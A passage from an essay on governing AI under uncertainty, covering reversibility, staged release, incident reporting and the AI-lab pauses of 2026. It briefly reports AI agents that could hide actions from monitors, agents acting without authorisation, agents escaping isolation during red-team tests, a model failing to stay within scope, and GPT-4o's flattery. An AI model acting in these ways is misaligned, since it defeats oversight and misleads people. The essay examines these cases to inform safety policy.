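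A pause without safety research would not bring the laboratory any nearer to the target. Gan finds that the laboratory can do better by spending the early months entirely on safety, then using its growing supply of computing power to catch up with the original pace of development. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety work, and they lose about 4% of the value of five years' service. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the regulator would have to make both promises without knowing whether it could keep them.

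What people learn may also go out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)* models a single firm deciding when to commit to AI, and finds no general rule in favour of moving quickly or waiting. A small trial is worthwhile if it teaches the firm something that will still be useful when a newer model replaces the current one. Evidence about safety may go out of date too. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, 15 years without a disaster count in favour of a technology even though it has been improving throughout. If AI could do much more in the fifteenth year than in the first, the early years would be weak evidence of what it might do next.

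### Harms that nobody has imagined

Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's model both require people to know what kind of harm they are looking for and how likely it is, so neither covers a harm that nobody has thought of. Koh and Sanguanmoo's more general model has the same problem, because the regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is bad and an estimate of the harm it would do.

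We could try to adapt the models by letting μ stand for the probability of any serious harm, including harms nobody has imagined. But to estimate μ, we would need to know how often earlier technologies did lasting harm that nobody foresaw, and nobody has a satisfactory count. We would also have to guess the size of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it is very large justifies a longer delay. Their result supports caution about unknown harms, but it doesn't tell us how long the delay should be.

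More fundamentally, people in both models treat the absence of bad news as good news, which is reasonable only if they would recognise the bad news when it came. Suppose that of 100 technologies that each look as risky as the one in the worked example, 50 are safe, 25 do harm that people would eventually recognise, and 25 do harm that nobody would connect with the technology. After a very long time without any alarm, people can rule out the 25 whose harm they would have recognised. Of the 75 that remain, 25 are harmful, so the probability of harm is still 33%. It will never fall to the 32% at which people ought to adopt, however long they wait.

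OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o gave this kind of false reassurance about flattery, which none of them measured.

Gans notes that AI might also concentrate economic and political power, a harm his model leaves out. He doubts that learning about this harm through tests or use would be enough, and thinks addressing it would require broader changes to institutions. His doubt fits the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the harm weakens the people who would otherwise undo it.

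For harms nobody has imagined, the models are most useful for showing how much reversibility is worth. In Gans's example, being able to undo adoption raises its expected value from 0.28 to 0.73 when the chance of harm is 30%, and from 0 to 0.34 when it is 40%. People can get this benefit without knowing in advance what the harm will be, but someone has to recognise the harm once it appears.

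## How can harms be noticed and undone in time?

In Gans's example, people gain a lot from being able to undo adoption, even if they do not know what harm to expect. Collingridge had built his own remedy on this idea four decades earlier. In *The social control of technology* (1980), he argued that people should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping it easy to change, even once it is in wide use. His advice comes down to roughly four questions about any decision:

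- If it is a mistake, how soon will that show?
- How much harm will it do in the meantime?
- How long would it take to correct, and at what cost?
- Does it leave other options open?

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson says Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma. One reason is that reactors take so long to build. American demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then much more slowly. Suppose a company that needs 100 units of capacity orders reactors that take ten years to build. If it plans for 7% growth, it will order enough to reach 197 units, but if growth is only 2.5% it will need 128, and 69 will be surplus. A company whose plants take two years to build would have only about 9 surplus units after the same mistake, and could make its next order smaller. In Washington State, a group of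 public utilities began five reactors in the 1970s, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

The smaller plants may therefore be the better choice even if their electricity costs more. But a decision can be easy to correct in one respect and hard to correct in another. Many of the quicker plants burned fossil fuels, and some of their carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. Someone who asks Collingridge's questions without knowing which harm is coming may protect the wrong kind of flexibility. A company that hosts its AI model can replace it overnight, which answers his third question well, but this does not help with the first if the harm is a gradual loss of skill.

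### How societies have coped so far

Parson reviewed about forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks. For each kind of risk, he asked whether people knew enough to choose a response and whether they had the power to carry it out.

| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar danger | Good | Contested, but usually enough in the end | Smoke from a new type of factory |
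| Complex system with many built-in precautions | Weak | Strong | Airliners |
| Dangerous scientific research | Very weak | Very strong | Making deadly flu viruses more contagious |
| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Weak at first | Weak, since the product is already in wide use | Smog from car exhaust |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Weak | Smartphones and teenagers' social lives |
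| Loosely defined group of technologies | Very weak | Weak | AI, nanotechnology |

Societies have managed the first three kinds fairly well because either knowledge or control was strong enough to make up for weakness in the other. Parson admits that society may just have been lucky in the research cases. Human-level AI might resemble those cases while it stays in a few laboratories. But he credits the control of research largely to public funding and small, close communities of scientists, whereas the leading AI laboratories are competing private companies. After release, AI would belong in the last two rows.

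Parson suggests more speculative studies of how people might want to use a new ability. He also thinks governments may have to act earlier and on weaker evidence, even by restricting some research. He mentions gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people own one, a government can do little about them. Rules made on weak evidence will often be wrong, so he wants them to be easy to tighten or relax, with technical experts making more of the decisions. This applies Collingridge's advice to the rules themselves. Parson says the drawback is that elected politicians would have less say and companies might have fewer ways to challenge a decision.

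### Studying effects before deployment

Technology assessment means working out what a technology will do to society before people adopt it. The US Congress had an office for this from 1972 to 1995. Parson finds that such assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance. They have tended to shift to easier questions or turn into paperwork.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments in which researchers build a mock version of a technology that does not exist yet, let volunteers use it, vary one feature at random, and record what the volunteers do. The mock version may be a written description, a fake app, a virtual reality scene, or a robot "boss" that a person secretly controls from another room.

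In their own experiments, which they began publishing in 2016, they asked people how driverless cars should behave when a crash is unavoidable. Participants wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. Regulators benefit from knowing about such a conflict early, and the researchers say their work has informed policy recommendations and some laws. But when driverless taxis reached San Francisco, some of the first serious complaints were about cars getting in the fire department's way, not about choices in unavoidable crashes. The department had recorded about fifty such cases in 2023 by August.

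Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may not know how they would behave in an unfamiliar future. The real technology may also differ from the mock version, as happened with studies from about twenty years ago that asked people about using nanotechnology to improve their minds. Society may change in the meantime too. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept robots as carers. The researchers therefore recommend studying technologies that are nearly ready and have moderate effects that appear quickly, and breaking AI into narrower uses, such as deciding which patients to treat first.

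An experiment like this might well have shown that GPT-4o flattered users, or that some users would become attached to the model. Such an experiment is much less likely to show what happens to a profession over twenty years. Computer simulations can include millions of imaginary people, as Rahwan and colleagues suggest, but those people will respond only in ways the programmers thought of.

### Releasing in stages

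A company can also release a product gradually, starting with a few people. Suppose the product harms one user in 10,000, and the company releases it to 3,000 people, then 300,000, then 1.2 billion. The product will probably harm no one in the first group and about 30 people in the second, which gives the company a reasonable chance of noticing the problem before the third release harms 120,000.

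OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In February it released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce false news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the danger may never have been very great. But in August, two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own copy of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce with about $50,000 of computing. So a staged release controls a technology only while nobody else can build it. And because OpenAI released the model's weights at each stage, it could have stopped later releases but could not have taken back earlier ones.

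Companies now usually give access to a hosted model in stages, and they can withdraw that access. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. In September OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

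The companies meant these restrictions mainly to limit misuse they had already foreseen, so the restrictions are weak evidence that releasing a system in stages uncovers surprises. OpenAI planned to extend Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days, which is far too soon for a slow harm to appear. Even if a release were spread over years, a society-wide effect would not show up until one of the last stages.

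### Watching after release

Medicine has the most experience looking for harms after a product goes on sale. In August 1998, American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies had developed a type of bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage in vaccinated babies. Health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000.

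Reporting worked because the blockage was unusual and typically came within two weeks of a dose, so doctors suspected the vaccine. Reporting worked badly for the painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but the manufacturer suggested that the other drug protected the heart. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a further trial found a higher risk with Vioxx than with a placebo. Researchers later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

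The European Union's AI Act has a similar reporting system. A company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one for hiring, must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The company has 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and 2 days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Companies that make the most capable general models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody knows yet how well this reporting will work.

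Incident reports work well for harms like RotaShield's, which are sudden and easy to link to the product. They would miss a firm that stops hiring trainees, because nobody involved would consider that an incident. Economists found the gap in young people's employment by comparing payroll records across occupations, much as researchers had to compare groups of patients to settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Governments could routinely collect such data on skills and hiring, starting before AI is widely used so that they have a baseline.

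Monitoring also fails if the system can avoid it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. Good records can still reveal a harm long after it was missed. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has gone back through its records and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

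### The promise to pause

Noticing a harm helps only if someone then stops it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate protections. It removed this promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in the version that took effect on 24 February. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not arisen yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

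Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous. Anthropic now instead publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and sets public, non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but decided that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause.

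The old promise would have done little about unforeseen effects, because it applied only to dangers that Anthropic had already listed, such as helping people make biological weapons. No company can write a threshold for a harm that nobody has thought of, so stopping such a harm depends on whether people are willing to stop for a reason not on the list.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped or postponed some of their work within months. Axios and OpenAI described OpenAI's August pause, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. The later entries in the table come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) and StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes Amodei's announcement.

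| Company and date | What it stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks | Its largest planned training run, also on hold, restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Training exercises that it considered riskier | Several weeks | It reviewed its safety and security |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
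| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | It plans to start in January |

The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* suggests that what people do during a pause matters as much as its length. During the September pause, according to The Tribune, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate when they should have been isolated, and OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a program that much of the web uses to compress data, so the repairs also helped other companies.

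OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its words, the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Testers could see this fault before release, and fixing or replacing the model took less than two months.

Anthropic's delay is more notable because no incident forced it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Smaller research projects continue. In February the company gave up its promise, partly because it thought pausing alone made little sense, but by November it was willing to slow down alone, at least briefly.

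Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check this, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its protections are good enough. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The same post concedes that Anthropic had told investors about the delay in October, in a document where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone something. OpenAI's repairs raise a similar problem, since METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes for the separate flaws they found.

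### Longer pauses and the law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down. He proposes laws that would let the authorities block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, to give people time to study it. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

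Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate, but resume slowly if China refused.

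The pauses of 2026 showed that a company can stop training for days or weeks and survive, which some people had doubted. None lasted long enough to test whether a company could survive a year behind its competitors, or whether those competitors would wait. The pauses were also too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, and even a long pause cannot reveal harms that appear only when a system is in use.

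### Reversing wide use

No customer had to give up a product in any of these pauses. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models remained available. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is closer to a real test of withdrawing a system, but few users were still choosing it by then. It would be much harder to withdraw a system that hospitals, courts and banks all relied on if every possible replacement had the same fault.

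Withdrawing a product can also do harm. When RotaShield left the market, rotavirus was killing roughly half a million children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries, where even a vaccine with a small risk might have saved many lives. Its two main successors, each tested in a trial of more than 60,000 babies, reached the market only in 2005 and 2006. If an AI system were diagnosing patients who had no doctor, switching it off might also cause more deaths than leaving it on.

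People can make a technology easier to withdraw by preparing in advance. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars around 2006, then started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. In 2013 American aviation regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because relying on autopilot was weakening their skills. A hospital could likewise have its doctors examine some patients without AI, keep the previous version of its software, and avoid contracts that tie it to one supplier.

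These measures don't require anyone to know what will go wrong, but they cost money and may mean that some patients get a worse examination. Until something fails, a hospital that pays for them looks less efficient than one that does not. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every hospital to practise working without AI, as they require fire drills. A hospital that could not get through a day without AI would learn how dependent it had become while it could still switch the system back on.
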